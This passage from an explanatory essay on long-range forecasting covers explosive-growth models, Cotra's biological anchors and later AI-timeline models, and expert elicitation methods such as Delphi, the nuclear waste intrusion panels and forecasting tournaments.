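If this account is right, the curve loses most of its value for predicting when AI will arrive. Roodman's formula assumes that the loop from output to people to ideas has never stopped, but in this account it stopped about 150 years ago and will restart only when AI can do the work of researchers. Forecasters would then have to date the restart from evidence about AI, and the long history would be more useful for judging what might happen afterwards.

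### Bottlenecks, old data and physical limits

Explosive growth may require nearly complete automation. Suppose that an economy needs its various kinds of work in fixed proportions and that AI does 90% of the work for free. Everyone moves to the remaining 10%, and output rises tenfold, then stops rising until more of the work is automated. Growth of 30% a year would reach that limit in just under nine years. Automating 99% of the work would allow a hundredfold increase, which the same growth rate would reach in less than 18 years.

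Growth also depends on how fast automation happens. In the 2018 conference survey described earlier, the median respondents expected AI to take about 25 years to get from 90% of paid tasks to 99%. If output rose tenfold in that time, growth would be just under 10% a year, which is three times today's rate but far short of Davidson's threshold.

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, and relaxing it strengthens the case for explosive growth. If software becomes almost free while nursing stays expensive, people will buy more software and perhaps use it to reduce their need for nursing. If AI and robots can do every task, scarce human labour no longer limits output. The disagreement is therefore largely about the last few per cent of tasks and how easily an economy could do without them.

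Even when experts consider rapid AI progress, they don't forecast anything close to explosive growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that if AI comes to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expect GDP growth to rise to around 4% a year. They also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop. The experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy.

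This is some evidence against an explosion by 2050, but it doesn't settle what would happen under full automation, since automating "many" tasks still leaves plenty of bottlenecks. Even 4% annual growth, sustained for a century, would make the economy about 50 times as large, compared with 5 times at the 1.7% that official and private forecasters typically expect in the long run.

The ancient data are another weak point. Most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so estimates of early output are mostly estimates of population multiplied by a small, nearly constant sum. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." An error of a few hundred per cent in the figure for 5000 BC could change B, and therefore the date, though it would still be true that growth was once far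 slower than it is now. Better data would not solve the problem entirely, because most of the series would still cover a period when extra output mainly fed extra people.

Physical limits rule out infinite output but not a very large increase. Roodman notes that the mathematics treats innovations as spreading around the world instantly, while real ones take time to adopt. With that delay included, output becomes extremely large instead of infinite. He also tried a version in which growth uses up natural resources faster than sunlight renews them. In that version, output grew explosively, then collapsed when the resources ran out.

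The sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people use. If energy use grew in step with output, growth of 30% a year would require all of that sunlight after about 35 years. Steady growth of 3% a year would reach the same limit after about three centuries. At either rate, output would have grown 9,000-fold by then, so this limit would not prevent 30% growth from transforming the economy.

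### When the curve gives the answer

The table below shows four economies that all grow at 3% today. One economy's growth rate falls linearly to zero over a century, another's stays at 3%, and the other two accelerate, with B = 0.05 and B = 0.5.

| Assumed path | Growth in output over the past 20 years | Output in 100 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing to zero | 1.93-fold | 4.5 |
| Steady | 1.82-fold | 20 |
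| Slightly accelerating | 1.81-fold | 26 |
| Strongly accelerating | 1.69-fold | Infinite after 67 years |

Over the past 20 years, the four paths differ by at most 14%, and a financial crisis or a pandemic can easily hide a difference of that size. If several curves fit about equally well but disagree this much about 2126, the forecaster's choice of curve determines the forecast.

A longer record separates the curves better, but the forecast then depends on where the record starts. In Roodman's series, output grew 99-fold between 1820 and 2019. If a curve of his form passes through those two points and ends with 3% growth, its B is about 0.11 rather than 0.55, and it reaches infinity about 300 years after 2019. If it ends with 3.7% growth, it reaches infinity after about 150 years. A forecaster should therefore refit her curve without the oldest data, then without the newest, and see how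 far the date moves.

She should also ask which outcomes her curve makes impossible. When B is positive, the simple formula can't level off, whatever the history. Roodman's shocks allow it in principle, but his probability of 1 in 10^69 implies far more confidence than 12,000 years of rough estimates could justify, so that confidence must come from the formula. In the model by Müller and colleagues, a prior that hardly changes after the model is fitted to the data is a sign of the same problem.

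The assumption may also go unnoticed when forecasters extend a projection past the last year anyone studied. Before the RFF project, US government estimates of the social cost of carbon used scenarios that ended in 2100. To extend them to 2300, officials assumed that the economic growth rate would fall linearly to zero, and a National Academies review panel noted that they gave no reason for this. If growth is 2% in 2100, the economy becomes about 7 times larger by 2300 under their rule, compared with 52 times larger if growth stays at 2%.

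## Estimating what transformative AI requires

Forecasters can't determine the date of transformative AI from the history of economic growth, so they need evidence about AI itself. One approach is to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then work out when somebody could afford that much. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer.

The amount of computation a transformative system needs is harder to estimate than the year that amount becomes affordable, because nobody has trained such a system, while people have tracked the price of computation for decades. Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt to estimate the amount in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI, while working at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation nature needed to produce human intelligence, in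 several senses of "produce", and used each estimate as an anchor, a starting point that she then adjusted.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, though she considers values from 10^13 to 10^16 plausible. Machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, so she assumes a transformative system built with the methods of 2020 would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per second.

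That is the cost of running the system. Training it costs far more, because it has to work through a huge number of examples. For the anchors based on neural networks, the formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation per second of experience, H is the seconds of experience in one example, and N is the number of examples. A second of experience is what a person would experience in a second, such as reading about four words. Cotra calls H the effective horizon. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system improved its performance.

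N depends on the system's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Cotra expects about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain. Judging by earlier systems, this many parameters need roughly 10^13 examples. The total is 10^16 × 10^13 × H, or 10^29 × H. Cotra's own estimate, which combines probability distributions instead of single values, centres on about 10^30 × H.

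H was her biggest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A system that learns to predict the next word gets feedback immediately. But transformative work may require mastering an unfamiliar skill over months, and a single training example of that might last a year. She therefore used three versions of this anchor, with short horizons (up to about 17 minutes), medium ones (up to about 12 days) and long ones (up to about 32 years).

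Her other three anchors come from different biological quantities:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for the 32 years it takes a person to reach peak productivity does about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading.
- **Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information. This anchor gives the system only that many parameters, but makes each example last between 1 and 32 years.
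- **Evolution.** Cotra assumed that our average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Typical requirement with 2020 methods, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 to 10^32 | 20% |
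| Genome | Between the short and medium horizons | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^34 to 10^35 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | Above 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgment. She distrusted the low anchors because companies would already have profited from transformative AI if it required so little computation. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, so a company could easily have paid for ten or a hundred times as much computation. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and gave less weight to those up to 10^27.

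She used a similar argument against the genome anchor. Mice have about as much DNA as people. If genome size determined the cost of training, a mouse-sized system that could learn new video games quickly would have cost only about $2.25 million to train, yet nobody had one.

At the other end, she thought evolution's 10^41 FLOP would probably be more than enough. By her figures, all of AlphaStar's training used less computation than the brains of the tiny, jellyfish-like first animals with neurons did in one second of evolution. She gave a 10% chance that even 10^41 would be too little, and thought 25% was defensible.

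### From an amount to a year

Cotra then needed to know how fast the requirement would fall and how fast the available computation would grow. She set a limit on each trend:

| Input | Rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Requirement halves every 2 to 3 years | 10-fold to 100,000-fold in total |
| Cheaper hardware | Price per FLOP halves every 2.5 years | About 2-million-fold by 2100 |
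| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2 years | 1% of the output of the largest economy |

Multiplying the three gives growth in effective computation, which counts a better algorithm as if it were more hardware. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* breaks her projected growth since 2020 into factors of about 10^3.5 from algorithms, 10^3.5 from cheaper hardware and 10^6 from spending. At her rate, hardware prices take 29 years to fall that far, so these figures describe about 2050. Effective computation would by then have grown from AlphaStar's 10^23 to 10^36, enough for a medium horizon but not a long one.

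Ajeya Cotra's distribution gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The probability rises much more slowly after 2052, partly because the remaining anchors require the most computation. Spending also slows. It accounts for nearly half of the growth in training computation up to 2050, measured in orders of magnitude, but once it reaches 1% of economic output it can grow only as fast as the economy.

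The 2052 estimate is for when somebody could afford the training run. A shortage of data or a ban on research could delay transformative AI past that date, while a cheaper method could bring it forward. Cotra thought these possibilities roughly cancelled out and rounded her median to 2050. She considered any median between 2040 and 2080 plausible.

### Which inputs proved wrong

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the expected growth rates with what happened, relying on a 2025 review by John Crox that used data and projections from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Crox put the true figure at 10.7-fold. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at Cotra's rate and 12 years at Crox's.

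Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices. She greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she expected. That error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the overall growth rate she forecast and the actual one, measured in orders of magnitude.

She had taken her figure mainly from one paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly optimise a system that doesn't exist yet. But halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year, so her adjustment explains less than a third of the error. The rest comes from the choice of task. Alexander reports that later research found tenfold differences in the speed of algorithmic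 progress, depending on how much room for improvement a task still had.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She worked mostly on the computation requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her distribution for it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Her work on this requirement turned out to matter less for the date. Alexander says that dropping every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same result.

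A later model based on Cotra's gave a date of 2030 when Crox put the new growth rates into it. This is evidence about how much the growth rates matter, but it does not confirm the anchors, because nobody can check the computation requirement until somebody trains a transformative system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise criticizes these models for assuming a link between brain-sized computation and AGI without demonstrating it.

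### Whether the anchors bear on the question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He thinks brains and computers use computation so differently that we can't infer anything about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

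He also expected researchers to find new methods that a steady rate of algorithmic progress would not capture. If today's methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover something better before then. AI could therefore come early through either rapid success with current methods or a new invention, and Cotra's calculation mostly covered the first.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates but mostly wrong about the reason. No new method has replaced the one Cotra described, and progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation. This supports using computation to measure progress, but it does not show that the brain is the right guide to how much computation transformative AI requires, which was the other half of Yudkowsky's objection.

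Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits on the date. If training with 10^41 FLOP would work, transformative AI should arrive no later than the year when somebody can afford that much computation and chooses to pay for it. A method that needs less computation would only make it arrive sooner. Yudkowsky's prediction of new methods is therefore compatible with an upper bound, though it undermines a median estimate.

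The evolution anchor is a less secure upper limit than it looks, because Cotra's 10^41 counts only the computation inside animals' brains. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, which could take much more computation. A forecaster who relies on the anchor should therefore keep some probability for higher requirements.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly restated the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. If the price of computation falls for long enough, people can eventually afford even an absurd amount. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that even granting this one, the date still has to be calculated. His reply works well for dates in the next decade or two. But a forecaster who thinks transformative AI requires a very large amount of computation has to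 assume several more decades of growth in affordable computation, and her date then depends mainly on that assumption.

### A worked example

Suppose the largest training run of 2026 uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the computation used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives a range of fourfold to sixfold for the period since 2010, and fivefold is the middle of that range. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective computation grows 15-fold a year.

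If transformative AI needs 10^34 FLOP with the algorithms of 2026, effective computation has to grow 20 million-fold, from 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If it grows by a factor of 15 each year, this takes log(20,000,000) / log(15) = 6.2 years, so it reaches the requirement in 2032.

Now suppose that growth slows to 1.5-fold a year in 2030. By then, effective computation has grown 15^4-fold, or about 50,000-fold, so it has to grow another 395-fold. This takes log(395) / log(1.5), or 14.7 years, which moves the date to about 2045. The table repeats the calculation for other requirements and growth rates.

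| Requirement with 2026 algorithms | 15-fold growth throughout | 4-fold from 2030 | 1.5-fold from 2030 | 1.2-fold from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^34 FLOP | 2032 | 2034 | 2045 | 2063 |
| 10^38 FLOP | 2036 | 2041 | 2067 | 2113 |
| 10^41 FLOP | 2038 | 2046 | 2084 | 2151 |

Transformative AI would arrive more than fifty years from now, after 2076, only if the compute requirement is high and growth slows severely. Without a slowdown, even a requirement of 10^41 FLOP takes only twelve years to meet. With a requirement of 10^34 FLOP, even growth of 1.2-fold a year gives a date in the 2060s.

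Cotra's figures are based on the algorithms of 2020, so they need converting before they can be looked up in this table. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2026, every requirement has fallen about 730-fold. Her evolution anchor then corresponds roughly to the row for 10^38.

Rising costs could slow the growth in computation. If the 2026 training run costs $500 million and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, spending would have to rise 3.8-fold a year to keep computation growing fivefold. It would pass $300 billion, about 1% of US output, in late 2030. If spending then grew only with the economy, at 3% a year, and algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective computation would grow about fourfold a year. That gives dates in the 2030s and 2040s.

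For growth to fall to 1.5-fold, algorithmic progress must also drop to about 1.1-fold a year. This could happen if researchers need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) analyses a model in which investment in computation also drives algorithmic progress, so slower investment also slows algorithmic progress. The model rules out AI improving its own software ever faster without more hardware. Someone who thinks such improvement is likely should give less weight to the table's last two columns.

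### Adding AI that does research

In Cotra's model, AI research proceeds at a steady pace until transformative AI arrives. But AI that can do some of the research could speed up the rest. Davidson added this feedback in his 2023 model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from slightly speeding up research to replacing researchers.

Davidson kept Cotra's method of estimating the computation requirement. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he then divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective computation it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. If it takes 10,000 times more, and effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the transition lasts about seven years. If partly automated research makes each year's progress take six months, it lasts about three and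 a half years.

With inputs close to Cotra's, the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. It also makes very late dates less likely, because a slowdown can cause them only if it begins before AI can do much of the research or is strong enough to outweigh AI's help. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the rate and ceiling of automation are very uncertain and largely determine the model's results. It adds that nobody has independently and systematically replicated Cotra's model or Davidson's.

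Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws rather than biology to estimate how much computation transformative AI would require. Scaling laws are measured relationships between the computation used to train a model and the errors it makes in predicting text. As those errors shrink, a reader needs a longer passage to tell the model's writing from a person's. If a reader couldn't tell a model from a scientist even after reading a whole research paper, the model could presumably do the work of writing one. The computation needed for that level of imitation is an upper bound, since a model might do useful research without imitating people so closely.

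A longer passage raises the requirement, much as a longer horizon does in Cotra's model. Users of Epoch AI's model can change the requirement, investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI offers the model as an illustration of what one might predict by well-informed extrapolation.

### From computation to length of task

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replaced the biological anchor with the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which people can measure today. METR estimates how long each task takes a human professional, then finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. Alexander says it was close to a day by early 2026.

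To get a date, a forecaster chooses the length of task that AI must manage before it can automate AI research. The AI Futures Project guessed that this length was between a few weeks and a few months. Suppose the best system can do tasks that take a person 8 hours, and the threshold is two working months, or 320 hours. That is a 40-fold increase, or about 5.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, it would take just over three years.

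This method almost never gives a distant date unless progress slows. Even if the threshold were 80,000 hours, the length of a career, AI would reach it in under eight years with a doubling time of seven months. The doubling time would have to rise to almost four years to push that date past fifty years.

The group's April 2025 forecast also allowed for a curve that accelerates, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 7 months, the next takes 6.3 and the one after that 5.7. An infinite number of these doublings takes 7/0.1, or 70 months, so task length becomes infinite within six years. Output in Roodman's formula also becomes infinite in a finite time.

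Critics of the forecast objected that this curve makes the starting point almost irrelevant. Even if today's best system could manage only one-second tasks instead of 8-hour ones, a nearly 30,000-fold difference, it would still reach any threshold within 70 months. The measurements are also too few to distinguish an accelerating curve from steady growth whose rate changed once. Alexander sees such a change around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation while answering a question.

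In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project again included computation, along with the feedback from automated research, and used task length to estimate how much progress was still needed. This avoids relying on a biological anchor, but most of METR's tasks involve software. The forecaster must therefore still assume that a system able to finish a long, well-specified programming task can also run a research project whose goal keeps changing.

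### Checking which input sets the date

A forecaster can test how sensitive her date is to each input by changing one at a time. In the worked example, growth of 1.5-fold a year from 2030 reaches the required 10^41 FLOP in 2084. A requirement ten times larger delays that date by less than six years. Changing the growth rate after 2030 to twofold a year moves the date to 2062, and changing it to 1.2-fold moves it to 2151. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the growth rate after the slowdown, for which she has no data.

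Cotra let readers change her inputs, but her published distribution gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, who studies the safety of AI systems, blamed her use of single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. If she had given algorithmic progress a range from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, the early dates would have looked much less surprising.

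The forecaster should also check what else each exponential trend implies by the forecast date. With 15-fold growth throughout, effective computation reaches 10^41 FLOP in 2038. On the assumptions above, the training run would then cost about $5 quadrillion, more than forty times the world's annual output. Algorithms would have improved about 600,000-fold since 2026, beyond the most generous limit that Cotra allowed. The trend must therefore slow before 2038, and the forecaster needs a separate estimate of when and by how much.

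## Asking experts and forecasters

Forecasters have no data on when growth in computation will slow, or on what people will drill for in the year 9000, so they can only ask people who know something about the subject. Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth (1991), in *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, point out that analysts rely on judgment anyway whenever they choose a model or a data source. Their only choice is whether to collect that judgment openly or let it go unnoticed. Collecting it openly, as probabilities with reasons attached, is called an elicitation.

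### Running an elicitation

Bonano, Hora and colleagues (1989), in *Elicitation and Use of Expert Judgment in Performance Assessment*, described how to do this for nuclear waste. For a question about 2100 or later, the steps might be:

1. Write the question for several dates, such as 2050, 2100 and 2200, and send everyone the same background figures.
2. Ask professional bodies and public interest groups for nominations, and let outsiders choose from them by published criteria, one of which is having no stake in the answer.
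3. Train the participants on questions with known answers, so that they see how often the truth falls outside the ranges they were 90% sure of.
4. Have each person write down an estimate alone, first for the whole question and then for its parts.
5. Let the participants exchange reasons.
6. Have each person revise alone and note what changed their mind.
7. Pool the answers, and publish the individual ones next to the result.
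8. Send the write-up back to the participants for correction.

People should write down their first estimates before any discussion, because their later estimates won't be independent. Asking about several dates helps check whether their answers are consistent. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance by 2100 and 31% by 2200 thinks that if it hasn't happened by 2100, it is very unlikely to happen in the following century, and should be able to explain why.

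### The Delphi method

The best-known way to organise steps 4 to 6 is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Participants answer a questionnaire without knowing who else is on the panel. A facilitator then tells them the group's median and the range covered by the middle half of the answers, and asks those outside that range for their reasons. Everyone reads the reasons and answers again, usually for two to four rounds. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a famous professor's answer carries no extra weight, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

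The rounds reliably bring the answers closer together, but this doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Suppose seven people name the year when full automation of labour becomes as likely as not, and their answers are 2045, 2060, 2075, 2100, 2130, 2180 and 2300. In each round, everyone moves halfway towards the median without having learned anything new about automation. The gap between the earliest and latest dates shrinks from 255 years to about 128 after one round and 32 after three, while the median stays at 2100.

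The facilitator can partly distinguish learning from conformity by looking at whose forecasts moved and how far. A good argument tends to move some people's forecasts a long way, often past the old median, while conformity pulls everyone's towards the middle. The notes from step 6 also help, since "I hadn't thought about surgery" gives a reason for the change, whereas "I was too far out" suggests conformity.

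The Delphi method has a poor record on long-range questions. Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND study, which used Delphi, supplied nearly all the expert forecasts in Mullins's sample, and 16% of those expert forecasts succeeded. Part of the problem was probably vague questions, which additional Delphi rounds cannot fix.

### Ten thousand years in New Mexico

Theodore Gordon, who co-wrote that study, was also among the 16 experts whom Sandia National Laboratories asked in 1990 about the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a radioactive waste repository 2,150 feet down in a bed of salt. Earlier calculations had shown that no radioactive material would leave it for 50,000 years if nobody disturbed it. The main danger over the 10,000 years that the regulations cover was therefore that someone would dig into the waste without knowing it was there.

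Hora and colleagues describe how Sandia sent 71 letters asking for nominations and received the names of 126 people, 70 of whom were interested. Three professors, including Hora, chose the 16 experts and divided them into four teams. One team had an astrophysicist who also wrote science fiction, a decision analyst, a geographer, and a physical scientist who had turned to social science. The experts toured the site and received training in probability. Each then did about two weeks' work over two months before returning to give their probabilities to specialists in decision analysis.

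Every team had the same question but could break it down as it liked. The Southwest team drew a tree of possible futures. Its members gave the United States a 0.1% chance of keeping political control of the site for the whole period. If it loses control, their averaged answers gave technology a 47.5% chance of advancing steadily, an 8.75% chance of declining, and a 43.75% chance of collapsing and recovering in cycles. The chances of an intrusion in those three futures were 2%, 11.3% and 13.8%. Ignoring the 0.1%, the total is:

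0.475 × 0.02 + 0.0875 × 0.113 + 0.4375 × 0.138 = 0.08

About three-quarters of that 8% comes from the cycles, in which people forget the waste and later regain the ability to drill. The total depends little on the 0.1% chance that the United States keeps control. If that chance were 50%, the team's other figures would still give a total of 6.6%.

The Washington A team instead based its futures on how much people would take out of the ground. In its four futures, consumption keeps growing as it has, consumption grows far faster, there is a war or political upheaval, or people recycle nearly everything. The team's averaged figures, which mostly leave out one dissenting member, give a 23% chance of an intrusion in the first 200 years and 17% in the following 9,800, so the yearly risk is more than sixty times higher in the first period. The other two teams also thought that drilling for oil and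 gas would end within 300 to 500 years. The experts therefore forecast much less drilling, or none, for most of the 10,000 years.

The dissenting member's answers show why it is useful to ask about both the whole period and the separate futures. His first answer for the whole period was 7%, but the analysts got 70% when they combined his answers about the separate futures. The figures differed because he had expected guards to keep people away from the site for centuries, but had answered the detailed questions as if there were no guards.

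The Boston team started from activities that could break into the repository, then asked what kinds of society would do them. For drilling, it took the historical rate in the region, 83 boreholes per square mile per 10,000 years, and multiplied it by factors for the value of materials and for what people remember about the site. The team judged that archaeologists would be fifty times more likely to dig if the repository survived as a legend than if everyone had forgotten it.

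Boston also shows that pooling can hide disagreement. When asked how likely high material prices were in the first few centuries, its members answered 70%, 30%, 75% and 30%. Their average of 51% could be mistaken for the answer of someone with no opinion.

The Washington B team combined levels of wealth, government control, climate and resource prices. It estimated a 34% chance of gas drilling in the area during the first 200 years and a 20% chance that the government would fail to prevent it, so the chance of drilling over the site was 0.34 × 0.20, or about 7%. The published summary nevertheless lists 0.93 expected boreholes per square mile for this team, a figure that results only from multiplying by the 80% chance that the government *does* keep control. Using 20% gives about a quarter of a borehole per square mile. Readers can find this error more than thirty years later because the team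 wrote down its steps instead of giving only a single intuitive number.

| Team | What it started from | Chance of at least one intrusion by drilling or similar means |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Activities that could reach the waste | 3.7% (oil and gas) |
| Southwest | Political control and the course of technology | 6.9% (drilling and excavation) |
| Washington A | Demand for resources | 20% (exploration and extraction) |
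| Washington B | Wealth, government, climate and prices | 1.0% (oil and gas) |

Hora and colleagues did not combine the teams' estimates, because the teams had defined intrusions differently. Those differences explain some of the twentyfold range, but nobody can say exactly how much. Analysts cannot ignore intrusion whichever estimate they use, because the regulations let them ignore only events with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance over the whole period, and even the lowest estimate is a hundred times that.

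The disagreement was much wider about wells for pumping waste underground, which the Boston team ran out of time to discuss. Sandia instead asked the team's members for figures by letter. Three replied, without giving reasons, and their answers implied probabilities of 1%, 29% and 82%. Hora and colleagues trust these less than the team's other estimates.

They think the qualitative findings may be worth more than the numbers. For example, two teams suggested considering whether to leave the site unmarked, since a monument might attract curious people. According to *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments*, analysts later estimated how the rate of intrusion would change over time by combining judgments about future societies with judgments about whether markers would survive and deter people.

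### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants, unlike the Sandia teams, had to try to persuade each other. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. About half were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in short-range tournaments.

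They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The institute rewarded accuracy on short-range questions and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For the distant questions, it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer. These were the final medians for events by 2100:

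| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| The same, caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of about two for a catastrophe from any cause and a factor of eight for extinction caused by AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

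That is odd if each side regarded the other as competent. If a superforecaster at 0.38% gave the experts' 3% equal weight, her estimate would rise to 1.7% using a simple average, or to about 1.1% using the geometric mean of the odds. A forecaster who keeps her original estimate is giving almost no weight to the other group's opinion.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that supports their own view when an outcome is too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. A more charitable explanation is that each side had already heard and discounted the other's arguments before the tournament began. The median forecasts are consistent with both explanations. Either way, the tournament is a useful corrective to Delphi because it shows that people may exchange arguments for months without converging, just as they may converge without learning anything.

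The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical about the risk from AI and 11 who were concerned. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was about 0.1%, and the concerned group's was about 20%. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the groups were still about as far apart, though they disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The institute had chosen the two groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show what experts in general think, but its persistence is still informative.

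### Thirty measures to 2122

Most questions in the persuasion tournament concerned disasters. In the same year Metaculus began a tournament on more ordinary quantities. It used 30 measures from the statistics website Our World in Data, such as fertility, carbon dioxide emissions, nuclear warheads and the number of chickens slaughtered for meat. Forecasters gave a value for each in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Asking the same question at every horizon is a good design because it shows how a person's uncertainty grows, and the early answers can be checked.

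Metaculus opened the questions to its community of over 2,000 forecasters, but on average only 19 answered each one. About 20 "Pro Forecasters", drawn from the top 2% on the site, separately answered 20 of the questions and explained their reasoning. At least ten of them worked on each of those 20 questions.

The forecasters expected a population of 8 or 9 billion in 2122, with some chance of as many as 20 billion. They expected most economies to be at least as advanced as today's Scandinavian ones, with cheap energy and much longer lives, and thought there might be far fewer sovereign states. Metaculus says its community considers singularities and existential risks more often than traditional sources do, so its forecasts are usually less conservative.

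But its summary of 2122 is closer to a scenario than a forecast. It mostly leaves out the probabilities, so "Lifespans are expected to be significantly longer" could mean a 55% or a 95% chance. Some of the predictions also depend on each other. Goods that cost close to nothing probably require very capable AI, and if that doesn't arrive, several other predictions fail too.

The prizes also favoured near-term questions. Metaculus paid $8,000 for accuracy on the 2023 questions and $8,000 for accuracy on the 2025 questions. It offered $4,000 for the 2032, 2052 and 2122 questions combined, and this was for comments rather than accuracy. Forecasters who wanted the money therefore had little reason to work on the 2122 questions, except to write a good comment.

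### What the LEAP panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people every month, so it can show how their views change, whereas a tournament provides only one set of answers. The panel consists of AI scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

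The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2050 if they do. The chance that they agree by 2050 is therefore:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would misreport a 40% chance as an expectation. The year is a median conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the chance of AGI by that year is half the chance of AGI this century. Someone who gave AGI only a 50% chance this century could also name 2050 as her conditional median, and her chance of AGI by then would be 25%. The institute's superforecasters gave 80% and 2047, which implies a 40% chance by 2047.

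The panel repeated one question from its first wave nine months earlier, about how important a technology AI will be by 2040. The ten-level scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', which could mean that they are skilled at revising forecasts or that they started too low.

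In the tenth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters expect that rapid progress in AI would lead to over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. These forecasts are also conditional. To estimate how much AI will add to life expectancy, a reader would need the probability of rapid progress and the expected gain without rapid progress.

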